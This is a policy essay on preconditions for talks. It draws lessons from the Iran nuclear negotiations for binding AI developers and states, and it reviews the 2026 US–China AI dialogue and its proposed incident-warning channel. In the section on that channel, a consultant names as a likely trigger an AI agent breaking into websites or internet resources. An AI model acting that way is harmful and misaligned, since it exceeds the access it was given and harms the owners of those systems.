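Enriched uranium can fuel power stations and, if enriched further, be used in a bomb. In 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend its enrichment work while they negotiated. Iran came to believe it was getting little in return and restarted the work in stages from August 2005. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium using 164 linked spinning machines called centrifuges.

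On 31 May 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, offered to join the European talks if Iran first suspended enrichment and let inspectors confirm it. China and Russia supported the demand, and the six governments offered trade and help with civilian nuclear power if talks succeeded. Iran replied that it would talk but wouldn't suspend enrichment first. The UN Security Council had already ordered it to suspend, and imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

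European diplomats kept meeting Iranian officials, but full negotiations didn't start, and Iran kept building centrifuges. It had about 3,000 by late 2007. In 2010 it began enriching some uranium to 20 per cent, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to get to weapons grade. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was running roughly 10,000 of them.

The six governments relaxed their demand in steps. In 2008 they proposed a six-week "freeze-for-freeze", in which Iran would add no centrifuges and they would add no sanctions while both sides prepared for full talks. That July a senior American diplomat, William Burns, attended a meeting with Iran. In April 2009 the Obama administration said it would join talks without waiting for Iran to suspend enrichment. In secret meetings in Oman in March 2013, American officials indicated that a final deal might let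 Iran keep some enrichment.

Iran and the six governments reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, on 24 November 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 per cent, though it never stopped enriching up to that level. It also agreed to get rid of its 20 per cent stockpile, install no more centrifuges and let inspectors visit its main enrichment sites daily. In return, it got sanctions relief worth about $7 billion over six months, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen money, which the other side released in instalments. Each side could stop if the other cheated, much as a hospital can withhold the second half of a developer's fee.

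On one reading, the precondition wasted years. By 2013 Iran had more than a hundred times as many centrifuges as it had used for its 2006 announcement, and the governments finally accepted the enrichment they had refused to discuss. Iran proposed a plan in March 2005 with an early stage of 3,000 centrifuges, and the full agreement of 2015 let it enrich with about 5,000. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept to a limit in 2005, since it had hidden one enrichment site until 2002 and would hide another until 2009.

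Defenders of the demand reply that it led to the pressure that eventually worked. The Security Council's order gave other countries a legal basis for sanctions. American and European measures in 2012 helped cut Iran's oil exports by more than half, and in June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to ease the country's isolation.

The harshest sanctions came three years after the United States had stopped insisting that Iran suspend enrichment before talks, so governments could refuse to trade with Iran while still meeting with it. Obama's officials argued that offering to talk had helped them win support for tougher sanctions. The sanctions probably contributed to the deal, but so did the American concession on enrichment, and the two came too close together to separate their effects. It's harder to find a benefit from the years without full talks.

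The precondition asked Iran to give up its main bargaining chip before negotiations began, soon after Iran had tried that and been disappointed. The precondition also let Iran strengthen its position while it waited. An AI developer can strengthen its position too, because it can keep training models while officials refuse to meet it. A hospital that refuses to buy a model at least keeps that model away from its own patients.

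### What binds a company and what binds a state

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A court can order it to pay or comply, and can seize its assets | The International Court of Justice needs its consent to hear a case and can't enforce the judgment itself |
| Inspection | A contract or a law can require it | Inspectors need its permission and it can expel them |
| Leaving | It can relocate or stop selling in a market | It can't relocate, but it can withdraw from most treaties |
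| New leaders or owners | Its contracts survive a new chief executive but may not follow a sale of the business | Its treaties survive an election, but a new leader may withdraw from them |
| Need for revenue | Customers and investors can leave | It can tax and borrow |
| Rivals | They can take its customers, but a regulator can bind them all | They can threaten its security, and nobody can bind them all |

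Courts have much more power over companies than over states. A company such as OpenAI has no way to veto a California judge's ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

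A new leader can also undo a state's promise quickly. In May 2018 President Trump pulled the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. By contrast, a developer's new chief executive can't cancel a contract with a hospital just because he dislikes it.

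A developer that moves from California to Texas still has to follow California's rules for the models it offers in California. Moving would help it more against a rule about training, because it could train a model in another country and sell it in the country it left. A state that licenses training would therefore need either similar rules abroad or the power to refuse models trained abroad.

### When a company is hard to bind

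A company can be sold or broken up, and whoever acquires its models may not be bound by its promises. In an ordinary merger, the surviving company takes on the contracts of both. But someone who buys only a developer's models and equipment can usually choose which of its obligations to accept. If the developer goes bankrupt, American law lets it reject many of the contracts it hasn't finished performing. A hospital whose contract was rejected would then have a claim for damages against a company with little money.

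Public pledges are even easier to leave behind. Inflection signed the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its models. Inflection and its pledge still existed, but most of the people who could have carried it out now worked for Microsoft. Microsoft had signed the same commitments, but a company that hadn't would have got the team and the technology without promising anything.

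A customer can require the developer to get its consent before transferring the contract, or reserve the right to end the contract if the company changes hands. A reorganisation can also give an outside party new leverage, as it did when OpenAI needed Delaware and California not to object to its plans.

A more serious problem is that a developer's home government can interfere with its commitments. In the Pentagon dispute, the US government tried to make a developer abandon limits it had publicly promised to keep. In June 2026, export controls cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models. If a foreign hospital had been relying on one of them, Anthropic couldn't lawfully have kept a promise of uninterrupted service, and the contract would probably have excused the interruption.

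Governments can block inspection as well. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The United States can classify information about a model, and the cyber test in President Trump's June order is already classified. OpenAI might have to refuse a European official's request for a result from that test, even if it wanted to help.

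### Putting pressure on a state through its companies

A foreign regulator can sometimes overcome a home government's objection by controlling something that its country's companies want. American law requires regulators to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China wouldn't allow full inspections of auditors on its territory, citing its sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if regulators couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the American audit regulator announced that it had full access for the first time.

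The demand was precise, the inspectors could tell at once whether they had access, and the penalty fell on companies that wanted American investors. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York. A similar rule for AI, such as requiring inspection before a foreign model can go on sale, might also drive away the developers whose records their government most wants to protect.

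European governments found after 2018 that companies may fear a foreign market's rules more than their own government's. The governments had promised to keep up trade with Iran to preserve the nuclear agreement, but that trade depended on companies they didn't control. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. Many left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total, because they couldn't risk losing access to American banks and customers.

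Some developers are so close to a government that an outside party is in effect negotiating with both. The chairman of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, and gave assurances to the US and Emirati governments. G42 reportedly also agreed to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It had good reason to accept because it needed American chips, which the US government could deny it. A court may be able to enforce the companies' contract, but if the Emirati government overrode it, the US would have to respond through diplomacy or by cutting off chips.

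The European Union may face the opposite problem with American developers. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a dangerous model off the market, and no developer can prevent that by appealing to Washington, but Washington can retaliate. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump said at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. If restricting a model would prevent $2 billion of harm in Europe, but Trump would respond with tariffs that cost Europe $10 billion, the Commission would have good reason not to act. The developer's home government would have made the Commission's threat less credible, even though the Commission kept its legal power to restrict the model.

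### Talks between the United States and China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led an AI dialogue between the United States and China in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although officials from both countries had met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

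The U.S. and Chinese announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage sets a condition for taking part. The governments also didn't have to agree on a name for the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's text uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

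Both governments had demands they could have made preconditions for talks. China objects to American limits on the advanced chips it can buy, and Bessent alleges that Chinese models have played a part in cyberattacks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. On a video call on 6 November, by contrast, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, but the two sides agreed to continue their trade talks, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports.

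Ten days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to some advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for closer communication about AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States had kept up its pressure without requiring China to accept it before talks, roughly as it did with Iran after 2009.

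The talks have produced little that anyone could enforce. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included this. In the Chinese account, Xi made the broader point that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

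This agreement is about as loose as one can be by Abbott and Snidal's measures. It creates no legal obligation, "major military actions" could mean many things, and no third party has the authority to interpret it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could accommodate. He pointed out that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In Fearon's terms, both governments think the balance of power could change after they sign.

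The incident channel is more practical, but it depends on companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its major developers report serious incidents to it, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggested a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. California's required reports go to the state government. The US government also can't warn China about an incident the developer hasn't noticed, as was initially the case with the Hugging Face attack.

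Gilad Abiri goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each state would promise to set preconditions for its own companies. This would ease the competitive pressure between American and Chinese developers, but each government would have to trust the other to enforce the rule at home, perhaps against a company that it values for its military work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using chips to check compliance. The chips would contain security parts from both sides, so that neither side has to trust the other's parts.

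The governments haven't yet settled the basics of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it isn't clear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

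Keeping the AI dialogue inside the trade talks made it easier to start, because officials were already meeting, but it exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, either government could stop the AI talks in protest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and China need a habit of talking before a crisis. The two countries could protect that habit by giving the incident channel its own staff and agreeing to keep it open whatever happens with tariffs or chips.
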